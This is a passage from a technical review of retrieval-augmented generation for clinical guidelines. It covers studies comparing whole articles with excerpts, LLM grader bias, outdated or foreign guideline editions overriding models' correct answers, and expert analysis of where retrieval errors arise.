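The better method also depended on the type of question. A language model sorted 185 of the questions by type, and a human check of 20 labels found 85% correct. Retrieval did better on 62% of the 47 questions about topics such as discharge instructions and the patient's condition, and full notes did better on 28%. The two methods did equally well on the 93 questions about specific facts, such as a drug or a laboratory value. Full notes did better on 54% of the 41 questions about changes over time, and retrieval on 37%, probably because retrieving separate passages breaks up the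 sequence of events.

Guidelines have no patient timeline, but some questions about them also depend on a sequence. To advise on a patient for whom two treatments have failed, a model has to follow a sequence through several sections, and retrieving separate passages could break that up too. However, supplying the full text may carry a different risk for guidelines than for patient notes. Most of a patient's unneeded notes describe the same person on other days, whereas the unneeded parts of a guideline give instructions for other people with the same disease, and a model that follows one of those instructions will recommend the wrong treatment.

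## BMJ Best Practice: whole guidelines against short excerpts

In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, Teya Bergamaschi and colleagues at Google Research (November 2026) measured how much the extra advice in a long clinical text harms a model's answers. They gave seven models 3,200 patient cases, along with either whole reference articles or short excerpts. In some runs the model had to find the text itself, and in others it received the right text. Comparing these runs gives an estimate of how much searching and extra text each worsen the answers.

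The articles came from BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for clinicians. Each covers one condition and brings together recommendations from several guidelines, with expert opinion where the evidence is limited. Like guidelines, they give separate advice for different groups of patients, and they are long. According to *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2025), an earlier version of the AMIE study, 100 of these articles averaged 36,000 tokens, compared with 13,000 for NICE guidance.

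### From articles to patient cases

Bergamaschi and colleagues used the US editions of 354 articles. Google's Gemini 3 Flash converted each article into four structured records: a decision tree for treatment and separate lists of competing diagnoses, investigations and complications. Each branch of a tree specifies which patients it applies to, what to give them first, and what to do if that fails. These records later served as the excerpts, so an "excerpt" in this study is a rewritten summary of one part of an article, whereas most RAG systems cut passages from the original text.

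The same model then wrote two to four patient cases from each listed item and each path through a tree. In the tree for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, one path leads to an electric shock to restore a normal rhythm in an unstable patient, and another leads to drugs that slow the heart and prevent clots in a stable outpatient. Each case came with a reference answer. After automatic checks, 32,621 cases remained, and the researchers drew 800 each on diagnosis, investigations, treatment and complications.

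All seven models are from Google's Gemini family, including two from its smaller Flash Lite line. Each model had to list possible diagnoses and write a management plan for each case, five times under each condition.

### The rating scale

Gemini 3.8 Flash graded every plan against the reference answer on a four-point scale:

- 4, adherent: the plan matches the recommendation or is an acceptable alternative.
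- 3, minor deviation: the plan is safe but not ideal, for example because it omits routine monitoring.
- 2, moderate deviation: the plan has a clinically significant omission or poor choice, but no immediate risk of severe harm.
- 1, major deviation: the plan includes a contraindicated treatment or unsafe dose, or misses a life-threatening warning sign.

Adherence is the share of plans that scored 4. A plan that gave the right dose of belmorast but omitted the potassium test would probably score 3, so it would not count as adherent. Plans with major deviations made up less than 1% of the total under every condition, so the differences in adherence mostly reflect errors that were less dangerous.

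The researchers calibrated the grader on 200 plans that nine primary care physicians had rated. It matched the physicians' scores on 178 (89%). This is weaker evidence than it seems because the physicians saw an earlier automatic rating before confirming or correcting it, and the researchers adjusted the grader's instructions using the same 200 plans. The physicians also rated 158 plans as adherent, so a grader that gave every plan the top score would have agreed with them 79% of the time. The calibrated grader rated as adherent 13 of the 42 plans in which the physicians found a fault. Differences of a point or two between conditions therefore deserve little weight, even with thousands of cases.

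### Adherence with each kind of text

In the baseline condition, the model received only the patient case. With web search, it wrote a set of queries and received the top two Google results for each.

Two conditions tested retrieval from BMJ Best Practice. The model chose up to five articles from a list of the 354 titles, without keyword or embedding search. It then received either the whole articles or only the records it had requested from them. In the two oracle conditions, the researchers supplied either the article the case came from or the one record in that article that matched the type of case.

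| Text supplied | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 71.6% | 74.1% | 83.1% |
| Web search results | 71.9% | 74.1% | 83.4% |
| Retrieved articles | 73.2% | 79.2% | 88.9% |
| Retrieved excerpts | 78.5% | 82.7% | 91.3% |
| Correct article | 77.5% | 82.1% | 92.4% |
| Correct excerpt | 86.1% | 88.4% | 96.2% |

Every model did better with excerpts than with whole articles, whether the model chose the text or the researchers supplied it. In the oracle conditions, excerpts led by 8.6 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and by 3.8 points for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The newer model is better at using a long article, but its share of non-adherent plans was still halved, from 7.6% with the whole article to 3.8% with the excerpt.

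Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite gained 1.6 points from whole articles it had chosen itself, but 2.8 points from writing four plans without any reference text and merging them into one.

### Losses from search and from surplus text

Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 7.3 points higher with the correct excerpt than with the articles it retrieved. This comparison combines two changes, replacing the sources the model chose with the right one and replacing whole articles with excerpts. The table shows how many points each change adds, depending on which is made first.

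| Model | First change | Gain from the right source | Gain from shorter text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Right source | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Shorter text | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Right source | 4.3 | 8.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Shorter text | 7.6 | 5.3 |

On average over the two orders, Gemini 3.8 Flash lost about four points from searching and about three from surplus text. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite lost about six and seven points, respectively, so surplus text accounted for a larger share of the smaller model's loss.

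The separation is imperfect because supplying the right source also removes the other articles the model had chosen, so part of the gain from the right source comes from having less text. Choosing the correct excerpt also requires knowing whether the case is about diagnosis, investigations, treatment or complications, which a real system would have to work out from the doctor's question.

Both Flash Lite models scored higher with excerpts they had chosen themselves than with the whole correct article, by 1.0 and 0.6 points. These differences are small and the confidence intervals overlap, so it is safest to treat the two kinds of text as about equally useful to these models. The models sometimes chose the wrong source, but the shorter text made up for those mistakes. The five larger models did better with the whole correct article, by 0.8 to 1.6 points.

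### Finding the right article

The search worked best when the patient's condition was already known or suspected. Gemini 3.8 Flash chose up to five articles per case, and the table shows how often these included the article the case came from.

| Type of case | Recall |
|---|---|
| Treatment | 97.3% |
| Investigations | 88.8% |
| Complications | 88.0% |
| Diagnosis | 56.1% |

Diagnosis cases are harder because the symptoms could point to many conditions and each article covers only one. For a patient with fatigue, weight gain and poor memory, the relevant article might be the one on an underactive thyroid, depression or dementia. Apawti gave a similar reason for missed passages in the Dutch guidelines.

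The 56.1% probably overstates the harm, for two reasons. First, the models already did much better on diagnosis than on investigations or treatment without any reference text, so they had less to gain from the article. Second, the scoring accepts only the source article. The instructions for writing diagnosis cases included a type in which the patient has a competing condition that the source article only lists. The article on that condition might be more useful to a doctor, but a model that chose only that article would be marked wrong.

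### How many articles to supply

Bergamaschi and colleagues also varied the maximum number of articles that Gemini 3.8 Flash could choose, from one to nine. The model chose 3.8 articles on average when allowed five and 6.2 when allowed nine. Recall rose with the limit, but precision fell from 58.3% with one article to 19.2% with up to nine. Adherence was 87.0% with one article and levelled off from a limit of three onwards.

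The researchers explain the plateau as a trade-off in which the benefit of finding more of the right articles is largely offset by the harm from competing ones. A rough calculation suggests that the harm may be small for this model. The correct article raised adherence from 83.1% to 92.4%, or 9.3 points. If finding it were equally useful in every case, and wrong articles did no harm, adherence would be

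$$\text{expected adherence}=83.1+9.3\times\text{recall}$$

With only one article, recall equals precision, so both were 58.3%. With up to five, average recall across the four types of case was about 82.6%.

| Articles allowed | Recall | Expected adherence | Observed adherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.3% | 88.5% | 87.0% |
| Up to 5 | 82.6% | 90.8% | 88.9% |

The observed figure is 1.5 points below the expected one with a single article and 1.9 points below it with up to five. With a single article, there is no other article to distract the model from the right one, so most of the shortfall must have another cause. The model may have followed a wrong article, or the cases where it chose wrongly may have been harder. The additional articles seem to account for only a few tenths of a point.

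A plateau would appear even if surplus text did not distract the model. By the same formula, a ten-point rise in recall adds less than one point of adherence, because the model can handle most cases without the article. The difference between whole articles and excerpts is therefore better evidence than the plateau that surplus text does harm. The calculation applies only to the strongest model, because the study published no such series for the Flash Lite models, which had more trouble with long text.

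*IRB* (2026), a study of automatically generated factual questions, found that models allowed to decline a question refused less often when given more documents, which increased both correct and incorrect answers. The BMJ test could not detect this effect because the Gemini models had to write a plan for every case.

### The small gain from web search

Web search raised adherence by only 0.8 points on average across the seven models, and no model gained more than 2.2. Articles retrieved from BMJ Best Practice raised it by about 5.5 points on average. Even merging four of the model's own drafts, with no outside text, raised adherence by 2.2 points.

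Bergamaschi and colleagues suggest that the models had already learned most of what the search could find, because the cases came from US articles and the models' training covers US practice well. This fits their finding that search helped more with recently changed and non-US advice. The search was also limited because the model wrote all its queries at once and could not search again after reading the results.

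The comparison with BMJ Best Practice also favours the closed collection, because the reference answers came from it and the model could retrieve the text behind an answer. A good web page based on another guideline might lead to a plan that differs in details. The grader was supposed to accept reasonable alternatives, but it judged them against the BMJ answer. The 0.8-point gain therefore means that a single round of web search brought these models little closer to the BMJ answers. A more thorough search could do better.

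### Competing branches

Bergamaschi and colleagues attribute much of the advantage of excerpts to competing branches, which are instructions in a long article meant for other patients with the same disease. They describe individual errors that show how these instructions can lead a model to a wrong answer.

In one case, a patient had lower back pain from an irritated nerve root, along with a weak foot and a reduced ankle reflex. These signs of nerve damage call for an immediate MRI scan of the spine. When given the excerpt, Gemini 3.8 Flash ordered the scan in most runs. When given the whole article, it usually postponed or declined the scan because it applied the rule for uncomplicated back pain of less than six weeks, which is correct only for patients without nerve damage.

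In another case, an older hospital patient had developed a dangerously high sodium level with neurological symptoms. The article called for an urgent brain MRI to look for bleeding or damage to the insulation around nerve fibres. With the excerpt on complications, the model's answer included urgent brain imaging and slow correction of the patient's fluids. With the whole article, most of which concerned fluid calculations, its answer included treatment for the high sodium and blood sugar but left out the MRI. Competing branches could explain this omission, but so could the length of the article.

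In a third case, the excerpt left out information the model needed. The patient had Crohn's disease (inflammation of the bowel) with a draining fistula, an abnormal channel that opens near the anus. The case belonged to the investigations category, so the excerpt listed only investigations. The model ordered every required scan and endoscopy but no antibiotics, because metronidazole and ciprofloxacin appeared only in the treatment section. It included them when given the whole article.

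Errors of this last kind were much less common than errors that occurred only with the whole article, and a system can avoid some of them by supplying more than one section. In the retrieved-excerpt condition, the model could request both the investigations and treatment sections, which would have included the information on antibiotics.

Gemini 3.8 Flash reviewed all of its own non-adherent plans from the two oracle conditions and sorted them into four groups. The percentages are shares of all plans.

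| Main error | Correct excerpt | Correct article | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted a first-line treatment or main test | 1.01% | 1.49% | 0.48 |
| Postponed an urgent action or underestimated the urgency | 1.04% | 1.58% | 0.54 |
| Misapplied a patient group, threshold or contraindication | 0.82% | 1.99% | 1.17 |
| Omitted a secondary test or supportive measure | 0.96% | 2.55% | 1.59 |
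| All errors | 3.83% | 7.61% | 3.78 |

Competing branches should show most clearly in the third group, which accounts for about 31% of the additional errors with whole articles. In one example, about joint pain from late Lyme disease, the article restricts the confirmatory blood test to IgG antibodies once the pain has lasted more than four weeks. The model followed this rule when given the excerpt, but ordered tests for both IgG and IgM when given the whole article. Competing branches can also cause errors in the other groups, such as the postponed spine scan in the second.

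The largest group, about 42% of the additional errors, consists of omitted secondary steps. In one case, a young woman had an autoimmune inflammation of the brain that an ovarian tumour can trigger. The model planned the neurological tests and intensive treatment correctly but did not order a scan of the ovaries. In an error like this, the model may have overlooked one item in a long text rather than followed a wrong branch. No clinician checked how the errors were sorted, so these shares are approximate.

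The study also cannot fully separate the effect of competing branches from the effect of length, because a whole article is longer and has more competing branches. A direct test would add unrelated text to the excerpt until it was as long as the article. If adherence stayed near 96%, the competing branches would explain the loss, and if it fell to about 92%, length alone would explain it.

### Excerpts and reference answers from the same records

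The excerpts had another advantage besides being short, because the treatment cases were based on the same decision trees. Gemini 3 Flash wrote each case from one path through a tree, with instructions to include details that fit every decision on that path. The reference answer contained the treatments recommended on that path. In the correct-excerpt condition, the model being tested received the tree, so it only had to find the path used to write the case.

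Suppose the tree for belmorast has a branch that reads "eGFR below 30: 5 mg once a day, potassium test after one week". The case describes a woman with an eGFR of 25, and the reference answer asks for that dose and that test. A model with the tree can read both from that branch, while a model with the whole guideline has to combine the kidney table in section 7.3 with the monitoring rule in section 9.1. The tree helps because someone has already combined them. This would help in a clinical system too, but the benefit comes from reorganising the text as well as shortening it.

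Errors in the records could also distort the comparison. If Gemini 3 Flash misread a dose when building the tree, the mistake could have carried over into the reference answer. A model would then be marked right for copying the tree and wrong for following the original article.

Bergamaschi and colleagues took several steps to prevent this. Their software checked each tree for structural faults, such as a final branch with no treatment. Gemini compared each record with the original article, then compared each case with both the record and the article. Cases that failed were retried up to five times. A later review of the results still found rare extraction errors in the trees, and no specialist had written or checked the cases individually.

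*From PDF to Evidence* (2026), a study of search methods for clinical guidelines, had a similar problem because a model had generated its questions from stored pieces of evidence. The researchers asked for questions whose wording did not depend on the stored text, scored every method against the same pieces of evidence, and manually reviewed 40 questions, a fifth of the total. These precautions are sensible for comparing search methods, but scoring every condition the same way would not remove the advantage in the BMJ test, because one condition supplied the record on which the reference answer was based.

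The size of this advantage is unknown. It probably matters most for omitted secondary steps, since a short list of required steps is easy to copy into a plan. Even if all the additional errors in that group were artefacts, the whole article would still have produced 2.2 points more errors than the excerpt. Surplus notes also lowered scores in the hospital-notes study by AlMannaa and colleagues. Excerpts therefore probably help, but by less than the published gap. In a fairer test, clinicians would write the cases and answers from the original articles without seeing the records.

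### Gemini as writer, respondent and grader

Gemini models wrote the cases, answered them and graded the answers. The last step is a concern because models can favour their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered 620 questions from practising US physicians, then each model scored and ranked all the answers with their authorship hidden. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other models ranked them, by an average of 1.2 places out of eight. Gemini 3.7 Flash had the largest gap in scores, giving its own answers 0.67 points more than the other models did on a scale from 0 to 5.

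These figures do not apply directly to the BMJ test. Ansari and colleagues did not test Gemini 3.8 Flash and had not finished their comparison with physicians' ratings. Their graders also had general criteria but no reference answer, which leaves more room for personal preference. Still, a preference for Gemini's style could make all the published adherence figures somewhat too high.

Gemini 3.8 Flash was the only model that graded its own plans, and it also scored highest, so comparisons between models are less reliable. Self-grading should have much less effect on the comparison between articles and excerpts, because the same model wrote the plans in both conditions.

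The problem is worse when the same model both improves a system's output and grades it. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) showed this by using a model to reorder the results of search systems from a public competition and then score them. Human judges gave the reordered results 0.68 to 0.72 on a ranking measure with a maximum of 1, well below the model's own scores.

The nearest equivalent in the BMJ test is the condition in which Gemini 3.8 Flash merged four of its own drafts and then graded the merged plan. If grading its own plan had inflated the score, Gemini should have gained more from merging than the other models did. It gained 1.0 point, the least of the seven models, so there is no sign of inflation.

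The grader may also reward exhaustive plans, because a plan with more tests and treatments is more likely to include everything in the reference answer, and unnecessary tests don't lower its score. When Bergamaschi and colleagues reworded plans to make them shorter or longer without changing the clinical content, at most 4% of ratings changed. The nine physicians wrote shorter plans and reached only 50.5% adherence on the 200 calibration cases, mostly because they omitted steps. More than half of those cases required hospital or specialist care outside the physicians' usual work.

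This tendency affects how to interpret the excerpt result, because a structured list makes a model more likely to include every item. That raises adherence whether or not a doctor would order every test for that patient. The study did not measure how many unnecessary tests the plans contained under each condition. Other researchers cannot easily check this, because the BMJ articles are licensed and Google cannot currently release the cases.

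## Guidelines from the wrong year or country

A passage can match the question exactly and still be wrong for the patient because it comes from an old edition or another country's guideline. Suppose the previous edition of the belmorast guideline reduced the dose only below an eGFR of 20, while the current one reduces it below 30. The two versions of table 7.3 differ in one number, so a search will score them almost equally. A model that receives the old table can follow it correctly and still recommend the full 10 mg twice a day for the woman with an eGFR of 25.

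*SentryLine* (Kumar, Najpande and colleagues, 2026) notes that the American Society of Clinical Oncology updated its guideline on breast cancer biomarkers in 2019 and changed the threshold for chemotherapy for many patients. Guidelines also differ between countries, even when they draw on the same research. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) gives the example of osteoporosis. US guidelines combine bone density with a fracture-risk calculator that has about ten variables, while German-speaking countries use a tool with about 50 variables in addition to bone density, age and gender. A treatment threshold written for one tool may not apply to a score from the other.

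### Cases that depend on the edition

The BMJ Best Practice study, *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, includes two more sets of cases that measure this problem. For the first, Bergamaschi and colleagues compared US articles from December 2025 with their September 2026 versions. Of 283 revised topics, 140 had changes that would alter a clinical decision, and these produced 630 cases. For the second, they compared 82 US articles with their International editions and wrote 731 pairs of cases, each matching a patient in the United States with one elsewhere, such as the United Kingdom.

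The cases involve patients for whom the editions give different advice. One is a 57-year-old man with stage 1 hypertension, a blood pressure of 130–139 over 80–89. His estimated risk of cardiovascular disease over the next ten years is 8.4%. Under the older US advice, drug treatment started at a risk of 10%, so he would have been advised only to change his habits. A 2025 revision lowered the threshold to 7.5%, so he should now take a drug as well. The revision also introduced a new risk calculator, but the old one puts him at 8.1%, also between the two thresholds, so his treatment changes only because the threshold did.

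The other published example is a 46-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes and a ten-year risk of 4.5% on QRISK3, the British calculator. US guidelines recommend a moderate-intensity statin for everyone aged 40 to 75 with type 2 diabetes, whatever their risk. The International edition follows NICE, which recommends routinely offering a statin only when the risk is at least 10%. So she should start a statin in the United States but not in the United Kingdom. Both recommendations are current, so a search limited to the newest documents could still return the wrong one.

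Seven Gemini models answered the cases. The table shows their average adherence, with several figures calculated from the published differences.

| Text supplied | Recently updated advice | US cases | International cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.9% | 69.2% | 58.1% |
| Web search results | 75.5% | 68.8% | 62.3% |
| Right edition | 85.9% | 82.4% | 77.0% |
| Wrong edition | Below "none" for every model | Below "none" for every model | Below "none" for every model |

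The updated edition added 15.0 points, compared with about 9.5 for the correct article in the study's main test. Web search added 4.6 points, compared with 0.8 in the main test. Retrieval can therefore help most where advice has changed recently. Web search still added much less than the right edition, and Bergamaschi and colleagues suggest that a single round of searching can miss a revision or return older and US pages.

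Without any guideline text, the models scored 11.1 points lower on International cases than on US ones. Their answers sometimes used British terms, such as calling 999 or following an NHS pathway, while applying US thresholds. A British doctor may find such an error hard to spot because the answer looks local. Giving the models the matching edition cut the gap to 5.4 points.

Adherence remained well below 100% even with the right edition. The models received whole articles, so length and competing branches probably account for part of the shortfall. The researchers did not try excerpts on these cases or check the automatic grader against doctors' ratings for them. Because they chose patients on whom the editions disagree, the drop with the wrong edition does not show how often an old file would harm ordinary patients. An old file would not change treatment for a man with stage 1 hypertension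 and a risk of 15%, for example, because he would get a drug under either threshold.

### When the context contradicts trained knowledge

The harm from a wrong edition depends on how a model settles a conflict between its context and its trained knowledge. For a question *q*, the model gives each possible answer *a* a probability, which changes when the software adds a context *c*:

$$P(a\mid q)\;\longrightarrow\;P(a\mid q,c)$$

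Suppose a model gives "start a drug" a probability of 0.7 for the man with a risk of 8.4%, and the old article lowers it to 0.1. The model now answers wrongly even though its trained knowledge was right. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) calls this pattern compliance.

Experiments since 2021 had used swapped names and invented counter-evidence to show that false context can override a model's correct answer. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) instead used advice that had once been correct. The study collected 317 reversals of official advice, 87 of them in medicine, and counted only the questions that a model answered correctly without retrieval. A single outdated recommendation, with no instruction to trust it, overturned 30% of these correct medical answers from Llama 3.1 8B and 37% from Qwen2.5 7B. When the prompt told the models to follow the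 document over their prior knowledge, the figures rose to 66% and 75%.

GPT-5.5, a stronger model, was no safer: it answered 83 of the medical questions correctly on its own, but changed 74 of those answers when given outdated text. This is close to a worst case, because the prompt apparently instructed the model to follow the document and called the old text "most current". Each document was also a single line with a year and a recommendation, whereas a real passage may contain more clues to its age.

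The same tendency makes retrieval useful. Qwen2.5 7B answered 51 of the 87 medical questions correctly without text and 86 with the current recommendation. With the outdated recommendation, it lost 39 of the original 51 correct answers. A weaker instruction would prevent some of those losses, but it might also prevent some of the corrections. Ahmed and colleagues tested current text only with the strong instruction, so the size of that trade-off is unknown.

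A model's trained knowledge is not reliable enough to settle the conflict either. For *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) wrote 721 multiple-choice questions from differences between successive editions of guidelines. GPT-5 chose the current advice in 70.7% of cases and the outdated advice in 15.1%. Accuracy fell gradually for newer guidelines instead of dropping at the end of the training period, perhaps because recent guidelines appear less often in training text. A model that rejected every passage that contradicted its trained knowledge would therefore reject many correct updates. If it were trained mostly on American text, it would also be of little use to a British hospital that wants NICE's advice.

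*Faithfulness vs. Safety* (Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues, 2026) is an extreme test of how far models will follow their context. It took reports of real clinical trials and replaced the treatment with a made-up word, an unrelated medicine, an object such as a bowling ball, or a poison such as mustard gas. The nine models tested mostly drew the same conclusions as they did from the original reports. Even when the prompt asked for scepticism, the replacements raised each model's share of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points on average. The questions asked what the supplied studies showed, so the task partly required models to take the studies at face value, but a doctor would still want a warning that the treatment was a poison.

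In *Task Matters* (2025), models relied more on their trained knowledge when a passage was less plausible. That tendency looks like a weak safeguard in the trial reports. An old guideline would also rarely seem implausible, because experts wrote it and it was once correct.

Retrieving both editions does not solve the problem. In *HoH* (2025), a test of RAG with outdated information, adding old passages to relevant ones substantially lowered accuracy, and old passages alone were worse than no relevant text. Similarly, in *HealthContradict* (2025), every model answered health questions less well with one correct and one incorrect document in the prompt than with no documents.

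### Why a publication date is not enough

Printing the year beside each passage seems an obvious remedy. Ahmed and colleagues tested it with 50 recommendations whose last day of validity they could establish from official sources. Each model saw the same old recommendation twice, once with a question date when it was still valid and once with a later date. They measured

$$G=R_{\text{valid}}-R_{\text{superseded}}$$

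where *R* is the share of questions on which the model chose the old answer. A model that always switched at the right time would score 1, and one that ignored the dates would score 0. In two further versions, the prompt also stated when the recommendation stopped applying, either in a sentence or in a small table.

| Model | Dates only | End of validity in a sentence | End of validity in a table |
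|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The low scores with dates alone are partly reasonable, because a recommendation from 2018 may still be in force in 2026, and its date does not show whether it has been replaced. When the prompt included that information, the large models used it almost perfectly, but the small ones often failed to. A hospital with a small model should therefore not rely on labels in the prompt.

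Asking the model whether a text is outdated does not work well either. Llama 3.1 8B labelled all 87 outdated medical recommendations as superseded, but also 39 of the 87 current ones. Qwen2.5 7B labelled most of the outdated ones "uncertain" and often followed them anyway when answering in a separate prompt.

### Keeping old editions out of the prompt

The safest way to deal with an old edition is to remove it from the index, so that the search cannot return it. The closest evidence is a simple test by Ahmed and colleagues, in which a rule favoured the newer document and the dates were correct. The number of correct answers overturned fell from 16 of 66 to none for GPT-4o and from 27 of 77 to none for a Claude model.

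Deleting a whole file when part of a living guideline changes can also remove recommendations that are still current, so the software needs to mark each recommendation separately as current or replaced. Researchers who review past treatment still need the old advice, which a developer can keep in a separate archive.

Another option is to keep all the documents and favour recent ones in the ranking. Ahmed and colleagues gave similarity and recency equal weight when they ranked a document *d* for a question *q*:

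$$\text{score}=\frac{\cos(d,q)+r(d)}{2}+\frac{I(d)}{10}$$

where *r* runs from 0 for the oldest year in the collection to 1 for the newest, and *I* is 1 if the text contains explicit wording about superseded advice and 0 otherwise. Suppose the collection covers 2006 to 2026, and the belmorast tables from 2018 and 2026 both have a cosine similarity of 0.94 and no such wording. The old table scores (0.94 + 0.6)/2 = 0.77 and the new one (0.94 + 1)/2 = 0.97, so the new one ranks higher.

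The formula can also rank a loosely related new passage above good older advice. A 2016 guideline that is still in force and has the same similarity would score 0.72, while a 2026 passage with a similarity of only 0.60 would score 0.80. A filter on "current" avoids this because it does not penalise age.

With correct dates, the formula reduced the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points in tests of two models on medicine and law. For GPT-4o in medicine, the share fell from 62.1% to 52.9%, so outdated advice still overturned more than half of the answers. The formula made no significant difference without dates, and it never selected the current document when the dates were wrong. A developer who takes a document's year from its upload date could therefore make the search worse.

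### Matching the country

The software must account for where the woman with diabetes is being treated. *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) found that emergency recommendations changed with the language of the prompt, because the model inferred the country from it. The paper proposes stating the patient's country explicitly, which is sensible because a German speaker may fall ill in London. But this is not enough, since the prompts for the BMJ cases already named the country and the models still did much worse on International cases.

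Models are also better at identifying some countries' guidelines than others. In *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026), how often models named the right guideline varied by issuing body, and no model did so in more than 60% of its answers for any country, region or international organisation. The software should therefore state the patient's country in the prompt and also use it to choose the documents.

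The matching edition raised adherence on the International BMJ cases by 18.9 points, which suggests a perfect country filter could add about that much. A real filter would add less where labels were missing or too broad. The "International" label is itself broad, because the articles it covers draw on US, British, European and other guidelines. Labelling each recommendation with the body that issued it would be more precise.

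### Showing the edition to the reader

A system can also show which edition an answer came from, so that a doctor can catch a mistake the software missed. SentryLine, which Kumar and colleagues built for ASCO's cancer guidelines, puts an "Updated guideline" badge on sources that announce a revision. It adds a note when the retrieved passages document a changed recommendation, and separately checks for answers that rely on an older version.

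The evidence that these features improve answers is mixed. Kumar and colleagues included questions that set an outdated recommendation against the current one. Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-R1 both gave slightly more fully correct answers to these questions with the update features off than with them on (46.3% versus 44.4% for Llama 3.3, and 55.6% versus 50.9% for DeepSeek-R1). On patients' questions, the features reduced DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers from 26.4% to 5.6%, but Llama 3.3 gave no wrong answers with or without them.

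SentryLine detects only changes that a guideline announces explicitly, so it gives no warning when a recommendation changes without comment. A model graded the answers, and the study did not test whether doctors notice the badges or act on them. Kumar and colleagues also recommend recording which guideline version the system used for each answer. A hospital that discovers an outdated file could then find the answers that relied on it.

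## Expert tracing of errors from retrieved passage to answer

In the Düsseldorf study, one author sorted 50 wrong answers by cause after the test. Kim and colleagues had 18 medical experts judge every step between the search and the answer, for both right and wrong answers. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B each answered 200 medical questions with and without retrieval, which gave 800 answers. The experts made more than 80,000 judgements about the passages, citations and statements. The paper first appeared in 2025, and a revision in December 2026 changed some of its figures.

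Both models date from 2024, so the results may not hold for current ones. Only 1.3% of the collection's entries (723,000 of roughly 55 million) came from guideline sources such as NICE and the World Health Organization. The rest came from PubMed, Wikipedia, medical textbooks and StatPearls, a set of teaching articles for clinicians. A system that searched only guidelines would have a different failure rate, but it could lose information at the same stages.

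### What the experts judged

Half of the questions came from *K-QA* (2024), a collection of questions that patients asked the online clinic K Health. The other half were multiple-choice practice questions for the US medical licensing exam, each describing a patient in detail.

The experts compared the passages and answers with each question's must-have statements, the facts that an answer has to include. In one example from the paper, the question is which drugs a pregnant woman with ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease, should not take. An answer must state that methotrexate and thalidomide are contraindicated. Mentioning that corticosteroids are low-risk is optional.

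Doctors had already marked the essential facts, or must-have statements, for the K-QA questions. For the exam questions, GPT-4o extracted them from explanations written by experts, so one of the tested models helped set the standard for judging answers. This is less of a problem when comparing answers with and without retrieval, because both were judged against the same statements. There were just over 1,900 statements in total, or nearly ten per question.

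The experts judged three stages:

- Retrieval: whether each of the top 16 passages supports each must-have statement fully, partly or not at all. A passage counts as relevant if it supports at least one, even partly.
- Selection: which of the 16 passages, if any, each reference in the answer comes from.
- Answer: whether each statement in the answer is true, and whether the answer includes each must-have statement.

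A passage could be on the right subject and still not support a statement. For example, advice that people with diabetes limit sweets to once or twice a week does not support the statement that they should avoid sweets.

Nine medical students and graduates judged the first two stages, and nine residents and fellows judged the answers. Two experts labelled part of the material independently. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.93 for the source of a reference, 0.76 for the relevance of a passage, 0.74 for the completeness of an answer, and only 0.51 for whether a statement was true. The same expert judged all four answers to a question, so a strict or lenient expert would affect the answers with and without retrieval alike.

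### Needed facts that the search did not find

The system used MedCPT, an embedding retriever trained on records of PubMed searches. Only 21.8% of the top 16 passages were relevant, or about 3.5 per question. For 31% of questions, none of the 16 was relevant. Together, the passages covered 40.7% of the needed facts. The first version of the paper reported this figure as 33%.

Searches for exam questions did worse than searches for patients' questions. About 15% of the passages retrieved for exam questions were relevant, compared with 28% for patients' questions. The search found no relevant passage for 37% of exam questions, compared with 25% of patients' questions. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the detail in the exam cases, where the medical history and symptoms can draw the search away from the point of the question.

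Short questions failed for other reasons. When a patient asked whether poison ivy is contagious between people, the search returned text about the comic-book character Poison Ivy and a 1992 film of the same name. Llama then described the character. A guideline collection would not contain that text, but it can contain abbreviations and other terms that have more than one meaning.

Three or four good passages could contain every fact an answer needs, so low precision does not by itself mean that information is missing. Coverage is the more serious problem here. In the first version of the paper, GPT-4o included about two-thirds of the needed facts without retrieval, so its training supplied more of them than the search did. Retrieval could still have helped if the passages had filled the gaps in the model's knowledge and left the rest of the answer unchanged.

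### Relevant passages that the models did not cite

GPT-4o cited 48.5% of the relevant passages it received, and Llama cited 27.4%. Only about 41% of the retrieved passages that GPT-4o cited were relevant, and only about 43% of those that Llama cited.

These figures look as if the models could barely tell relevant passages from irrelevant ones, but the mix they received explains much of the result. Let *π* be the share of supplied passages that are relevant, *r* the share of relevant passages that the model cites, and *f* the share of irrelevant passages that it cites. Then

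$$\text{citation precision}=\frac{r\,\pi}{r\,\pi+f\,(1-\pi)}$$

For GPT-4o, *π* is 0.218, *r* is 0.485 and precision is about 0.41, so *f* is about 0.19. GPT-4o was about two and a half times as likely to cite a relevant passage as an irrelevant one, but most of its citations were still irrelevant because irrelevant passages outnumbered relevant ones by nearly four to one. The same calculation for Llama gives an *f* of about 0.10. Llama cited fewer passages of both kinds but was similarly selective.

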